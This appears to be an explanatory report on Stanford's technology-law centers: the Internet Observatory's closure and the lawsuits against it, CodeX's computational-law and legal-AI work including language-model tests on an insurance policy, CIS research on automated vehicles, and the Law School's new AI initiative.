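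Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. DiResta left in June 2024, when Stanford did not renew her contract. That month Platformer, in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, reported that another employee's contract had also run out and that managers had told others on the eight-person team to look for new jobs. Its sources said the Observatory would do no more research on elections. By then conservative groups had sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending them. The House committee had also published students' names.

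Stanford disputed the story. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in a public statement that the university "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure." It said Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons and was still teaching at Stanford. It acknowledged funding trouble, with its founding grants almost used up. It said its work would continue under Jeff Hancock, its faculty director, in line with his own research.

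The two accounts agree on much of what would happen next. Platformer also reported that Hancock would take over the remaining work, including child safety. The accounts differ on elections. The Observatory promised to keep studying "psychological and media research questions" about misinformation in 2024, which is much narrower than tracking rumors as they spread and reporting them to platforms. The Partnership did not operate in the 2024 election, so Platformer was right about the part of the Observatory's work that critics had attacked.

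The cause of the closure is more disputed. Two years later, DiResta (2026) wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that Stanford closed the Observatory "after the combined weight of lawsuits, subpoenas, and political pressure." She is grateful that the university paid for the legal defense, but says it did not want to defend the research in public. She was a defendant and lost her job, so she is hardly neutral. America First Legal also connected the closure with its lawsuit and Jordan's investigation, but it had reason to take credit. Stanford would not want to admit that politicians could close a research program.

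The most likely explanation is that money and pressure both mattered. Craig Newmark's gift dated from the Observatory's first year, so the founding money may have been running out five years later. But universities often find new money for programs they want to keep, and the investigations probably made that harder by frightening donors and making the Observatory expensive to defend.

### *Hines v. Stamos*

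The America First Legal case continued for two years after the Observatory ended. Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana who had been sympathetic to similar claims, presided. In 2023, he had restricted federal officials' contact with social media companies in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Supreme Court threw out that order in June 2024. According to Scientific American, the Court found no specific evidence that government pressure had unduly influenced the platforms' decisions.

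In December 2024 Doughty let the plaintiffs in *Hines* demand documents about the defendants' connections to Louisiana. On July 1, 2026 he dismissed the case. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* quotes extracts from the ruling, in which Doughty found no evidence that either project had flagged a post by Hines to Facebook. Nineteen tickets involved Hoft or his website, and the researchers had recommended removing some of his posts, but the tickets did not show that the platforms acted because of those recommendations. Doughty first dismissed the case with prejudice, which would have prevented the plaintiffs from filing it again, then changed the order to "without prejudice" and gave no reason.

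Only Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on November 24, 2026. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) reports the ruling and quotes the opinion at length. Hines based her argument on timing. The Democratic National Committee had sent the Partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one of hers, and Facebook took action against her page a day later. The judges found no communication between the Partnership and Facebook about her, and Facebook had never moderated that post. Her lawyers suggested that evidence might exist in Slack or Zoom messages, but they had not asked for those messages in the lower court.

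Both courts ruled on whether the plaintiffs could sue, mainly on standing, which requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant probably caused the harm. They did not decide whether a university project would violate the First Amendment by flagging posts at the government's request. Even with three years and a chance to collect documents, the plaintiffs could not connect the researchers to any of the moderation they complained about.

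### What survived

Hancock took over the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, an annual research conference, and a group that shares teaching materials. The journal had its own grant from the Omidyar Network. The Tech Impact and Policy Center has since taken over the journal and conference. Some child safety research also continued, including the 2025 study of AI CSAM.

The political attention also continued into late 2025, when Jordan wrote to Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, about a speech she had given at Stanford that September. According to an article on the House Judiciary Committee website, he called her ties to the university "troubling" because of its past work.

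Pfefferkorn announced her move to HAI in July 2024, a month after the Platformer story on the Observatory's wind-down. In *New Role at Stanford*, she said she was moving because she wanted to "devote more of my time to studying AI’s effects on society," and that some of her most influential work since 2018 had been about AI. She also described the previous months as "tumultuous" for the country, her workplace and herself. The trouble at the Observatory may well have affected the timing, but the new job also suited the research she was already doing.

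## CodeX, CIS and AI work inside the Law School

Keller, King and Pfefferkorn took their work from CIS to organizations outside the Law School. CodeX had more influence than CIS on the Law School's own AI programs. It had spent two decades studying how software can apply the law rather than how the law should treat technology.

### What CodeX does

CodeX started in 2005 as a joint venture between the Law School and the computer science department, according to Stanford Law School. Its founders included Roland Vogl, who has run it ever since, and the computer scientist Michael Genesereth, now its research director. Larry Kramer, who was dean of the Law School at the time, recalls in Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX’s 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership* that CodeX was meant to develop ideas for better legal services and put them into practice, as well as do research.

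CodeX now has two areas of research besides computational law. "Augmented legal practice" covers tools for lawyers, judges and people who need legal help. Legal analytics uses data science and AI to understand and predict what the law does.

Genesereth's *Computational Law* describes computational law as the automation of legal analysis. TurboTax is a simple example, because it works out what a person owes and can point to the relevant part of the tax code. A legal search service such as Westlaw doesn't count, because it finds documents that a human still has to interpret.

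His method is to write facts and rules as logical statements and let the computer derive the consequences. Suppose a company forbids managers to share an office with the people they manage. If John manages Ken and both are in office 22, the computer can conclude that they are breaking the rule. It can also work backward from the rule to find a seating plan that complies.

Genesereth wants to put this kind of reasoning into everyday devices. He compares this to having a friendly police officer in the back seat who tells the driver the speed limit, or whether a U-turn is legal, before the driver makes a mistake. Harry Surden led one of the first CodeX projects, an attempt to build legal rules into architects' design software in the same way, but the project ran out of money before it was finished.

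### An insurance policy as code

Insurance is a natural subject for CodeX because the product is itself a contract, as CodeX's *Computable Contracts and Insurance* (2021) points out. A computable contract is one whose terms, or at least the most important ones, are written as a program. CodeX prefers logic programming for this, partly because contract clauses already read like rules.

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable Access to Justice*, used a simplified policy that pays a benefit to customers who go into the hospital. One of the coauthors was Megan Ma, then at CodeX. Leaving out a few details, the policy pays if all of these conditions hold:

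1. The customer has signed the agreement, paid the premium and not misled the insurer, and the hospital stay falls within a year of the policy's start.
2. The customer had a wellness visit within six months of the start and sent written confirmation within seven. Until the seven months are up, this condition doesn't prevent payment.
3. The reason for the stay is sickness or accidental injury.
4. The sickness or injury did not arise from skydiving or from service in the military, the fire service or the police.
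5. The customer is under 80.

In one of the nine test claims, a customer fell while traveling abroad and confirmed the wellness visit eight months after the policy began. The researchers gave "no" as the correct answer but never said when the customer fell. If the customer was hospitalized after the seven-month deadline, the second condition fails and the insurer owes nothing. If the fall happened in the third month, the deadline had not yet passed and the policy pays.

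Another claim comes from a serving police officer who confirmed his wellness visit on time and whose son bit him on the ankle. The claim is covered because the injury did not come from police work. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) put the same claims directly to seven language models, ten times each. Six got this claim wrong every time. The seventh, OpenAI's o1-preview, got it right nine times.

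A logic program would apply the conditions the same way every time, but someone still has to describe the bite to it. In the program that o1-preview wrote for the 2024 paper, each claim has one reason for the hospital stay. The officer is paid if a clerk enters "accidental injury" but not if the clerk enters "police service." The clerk therefore has to decide what "arising out of" police service means, which is the hard legal question, before the program runs.

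Genesereth acknowledges this limit. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park does not settle whether a bicycle or a stroller is a vehicle. He proposes letting people make such judgments when they enter the data, or avoiding rules that depend on them. He thinks computational law suits detailed statutes, such as building codes, much better than areas of law where judges have wide discretion.

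Writing these programs by hand is slow, so the researchers also tested whether language models could do it. In 2024 each model translated both the policy and the nine claims into code. The programs from o1-preview answered an average of 7.5 claims correctly, and those from GPT-4o only 2.4. The 2025 test was easier because the claims were already in code and the researchers told the models in advance which facts a claim would contain. Three of the four models wrote programs that answered all nine claims correctly every time.

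Longer contracts were harder. CodeX had experts encode Stanford's student health plan in a tool called the Insurance Analyst, and the researchers asked the models to reproduce two of its sections on infertility treatment. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% and 87%, while the other three scored no higher than 72% on either. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

### What a CIS scholar would ask

A CIS scholar would be more interested in how the program affects the customer than in whether it gives the right answer. The scholar would ask whether the police officer can find out that a clerk entered the wrong reason, whether he can appeal, and who is responsible if the mistake is in the code and affects thousands of people.

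The CodeX insurance initiative would also raise privacy concerns, because it aims to let customers ask real and hypothetical questions about their coverage. A student who asks whether her plan pays for infertility treatment reveals something about her health, even if she never makes a claim. CodeX's 2021 paper says that insurers must comply with privacy law and protect the data, but it also lists better data about customers as a benefit. A CIS scholar would be more likely to ask whether existing law protects the student well enough, as King did with chatbots.

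The same difference appears in a later version of the back-seat idea. In *The Cop in the Backseat*, Genesereth (2021) imagines a dashboard that shows drivers their fines and insurance premiums rising as they speed. He wonders whether they would drive more carefully, while a privacy scholar would want to know who else receives the data.

Both questions came up at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law that Stanford Law School hosted in April 2013. Woodrow Hartzog, a CIS affiliate, and Greg Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets. All had exact data on the car's speed and the speed limits, but their programs issued different numbers of tickets. Some programmers, for example, punished every violation, while others tolerated small ones. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said they would not want to drive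 on roads policed by their own programs, and the remaining programmer wanted a secret exemption for herself.

In the experiment, encoding even a speed limit required choices that a legislature or court would normally make, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave the encoding of law to contractors. Surden, of CodeX, moderated the session and didn't dispute this. He pointed out that TurboTax already contains many such choices, which the tax authorities accept more or less without question.

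### How much the two centers share

CIS and CodeX overlap mostly in their parent program and their subjects. There is little evidence that they run overlapping programs, beyond what Surden and Hartzog's session might suggest.

The closest staff connection is through LST. Vogl runs both LST and CodeX, and Ma was associate director of both. Neither is on the CIS staff. None of the 60 affiliates on Stanford CIS's *People* page is among the six leaders and professors listed by CodeX. The two centers could still share a fellow, since the CodeX list leaves out most of its fellows. But CodeX recruited its own fellows. In a call for applications for 2013–14, Vogl offered them one or two years at the Law School working with computer scientists and other scholars.

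Shared events are easier to find, although other groups usually organized them. CIS, but not CodeX, sponsored the 2013 We Robot conference, according to Stanford Law School's *We Robot* (2013). When the conference returned to Stanford in 2018, the *We Robot* (2018) program included Bryan Casey of CodeX as well as Hartzog and Ryan Calo, another CIS affiliate. The conference had its own organizers, so it is weak evidence of a joint program. There is no sign that the two centers ran a research project together.

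CodeX and CIS also deal with companies differently. CodeX lets insurers sponsor particular lines of research, with separate agreements on who owns the results, which the CIS rule on gifts would not allow. This arrangement suits a center that builds tools with an industry, but it would be awkward for one that may need to criticize the same companies.

### Automated driving

Self-driving cars are the best test of the distinction, because both centers worked on them. CIS first asked whether the cars were legal. Bryant Walker Smith was a fellow at both CIS and the engineering school's Center for Automotive Research, according to the Daily Journal. In November 2012 he completed a study titled *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2012).

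Smith reviewed international, federal and state law and found no outright ban on driverless cars, although newspapers had reported that they were illegal in all 50 states. In a summary with the same title, Smith (2013) argued that a new activity is not illegal just because no law permits it. Nevada, Florida and California had therefore mainly regulated automated cars rather than legalized them, as the press had reported. Nevada required special registration for the car and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, did not.

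The strongest legal objection came from the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is always able to control it. No state can override a treaty. Smith thought that a person who could intervene would satisfy the rule, and that a car with nobody at the wheel probably would too if it drove as safely and lawfully as a human. The second argument is less secure because it treats good driving as a form of control, which is one reason his title includes the word "probably".

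He also left some questions open. New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, even if the car was steering. Traffic laws often call for "reasonable" driving, and courts judge a driver's quick decision after the fact, but in an automated car a designer may have made that decision years earlier.

CIS also took the subject to lawmakers and companies. In the same month as Smith's study, it held a panel with Nevada officials and Google's legal director on how an autonomous driving bill becomes law. Hauert (2012) reported in *Stanford hosts panel on making autonomous cars legal* that Smith moderated.

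The carmakers on the CIS donor list last gave in this period, probably because of the work on driving, which concerned them more directly than almost anything else at CIS. Smith's conclusion also suited them, but the gifts were unrestricted and there is no evidence that they influenced the study. His argument rests on published laws, so other lawyers could check it.

Surden gave a talk on self-driving cars at CodeX in 2015, based on work with Mary-Anne Williams of the University of Technology Sydney. People can usually guess what other people are about to do. A pedestrian who catches a driver's eye has some idea whether the driver will stop. Computers are harder to predict. CodeX's *Baby, You Can Drive My Car* reports that Surden discussed designing cars to signal what they are about to do and asked whether the law should encourage such designs.

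A 2018 CodeX conference session dealt with liability. Darling's *Autonomous Vehicles and The Law* describes research by Casey on companies that run large fleets. Such a company can predict roughly how many accidents it will have and treat the compensation as a business cost. Casey's work drew on Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which people should take a precaution when P × L > B. P is the probability of an accident, L is the resulting loss, and B is the cost of the precaution. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $500, so a $300 precaution is worth taking and a $700 one is not.

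But compensation includes lost wages, so injuring a rich person costs more. A fleet programmed to minimize its payouts might therefore drive more slowly in rich neighborhoods, which would follow the formula but strike most people as outrageous.

Surden's and Casey's questions would have suited CIS because they concern what the law should do about a technology, not how to turn law into code. The distinction between the centers describes their main work well, but CodeX scholars have often worked on the kind of question CIS studies.

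### liftlab and the Law School AI Initiative

On September 15, 2025, the Law School launched the Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab, or liftlab. Its faculty director is Julian Nyarko, a law professor who studies contracts and language models and is also listed as CodeX faculty. Ma left her post as CodeX's associate director to become liftlab's executive director, though CodeX still lists her as a research fellow. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025) credits CodeX with laying the groundwork and does not mention CIS.

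The lab builds and tests AI tools for legal services. One, made with HAI, uses thousands of court opinions to find contract language that has often led to disputes. Another is a voice agent that conducts first interviews with people seeking help from the school's immigration clinic. The lab's founding advisors include several law firms and the legal AI company Harvey.

Nyarko and Ma also found a problem that would be hard to solve with logic programming. They asked 12 experienced lawyers to review a dozen contracts. According to Stanford Law School's *Law, Disrupted*, all 12 thought the contracts were bad but disagreed on why. A tool that writes good contracts therefore has to follow somebody's opinion of what makes a contract good.

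liftlab belongs to the Stanford Law School AI Initiative, which coordinates the school's work on AI. Nyarko chairs it with Nathaniel Persily, the former co-director of the Cyber Policy Center. Nyarko mainly works on AI for lawyers, while Persily brings experience in technology policy, so the Initiative covers both of the questions that once separated CodeX from CIS. In 2026 it appointed Irene Liu as executive director. She had advised the California Senate on AI, and had earlier worked at the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and several technology companies, according to Stanford Law School.

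The Initiative has 13 affiliates. Stanford Law School's *Affiliated Organizations* describes the four most relevant ones as follows:

| Affiliate | Description |
|---|---|
| CIS | A public interest program on how new technologies affect free speech, privacy, innovation and democratic values |
| CodeX | A research center that helped lay the groundwork for legal AI and works on computational law, legal practice and analytics |
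| LST | A program on how science and technology, including AI, are changing law, policy and society |
| Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) | A lab that helps governments design and evaluate policies and technologies based on data |

Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and Law* page discusses CodeX, liftlab, RegLab and the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession, but not CIS. Barbara van Schewick, the CIS director, is not among the ten professors listed there. The CIS entry doesn't mention AI either, but that alone means little, because the Rhode Center does a lot of AI work and its entry doesn't mention AI.

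### What affiliation brings

It is unclear whether affiliates get money or staff from the Initiative. *Law, Disrupted* says they are "supported through" it, but describes the support as helping to "align and amplify their work," which sounds more like coordination and publicity than money or staff.

The Rhode Center and liftlab are also starting a joint project on the future of law firms. Nyarko has written a paper with Daniel Ho on testing legal AI. They argue that law firms are buying AI tools with little independent evidence of how well the tools work. Ho is the founding director of RegLab, which works with agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service. In April 2026 CodeX gave him its annual prize for his research on AI and government, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026).

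The Initiative isn't responsible for all of these connections, since some are older. For example, after a CodeX panel in 2022, Ma and the law firm Three Crowns began planning a training tool that became a liftlab simulator for practicing cross-examination. There is no public evidence that affiliation has brought CIS money, staff or a joint project.
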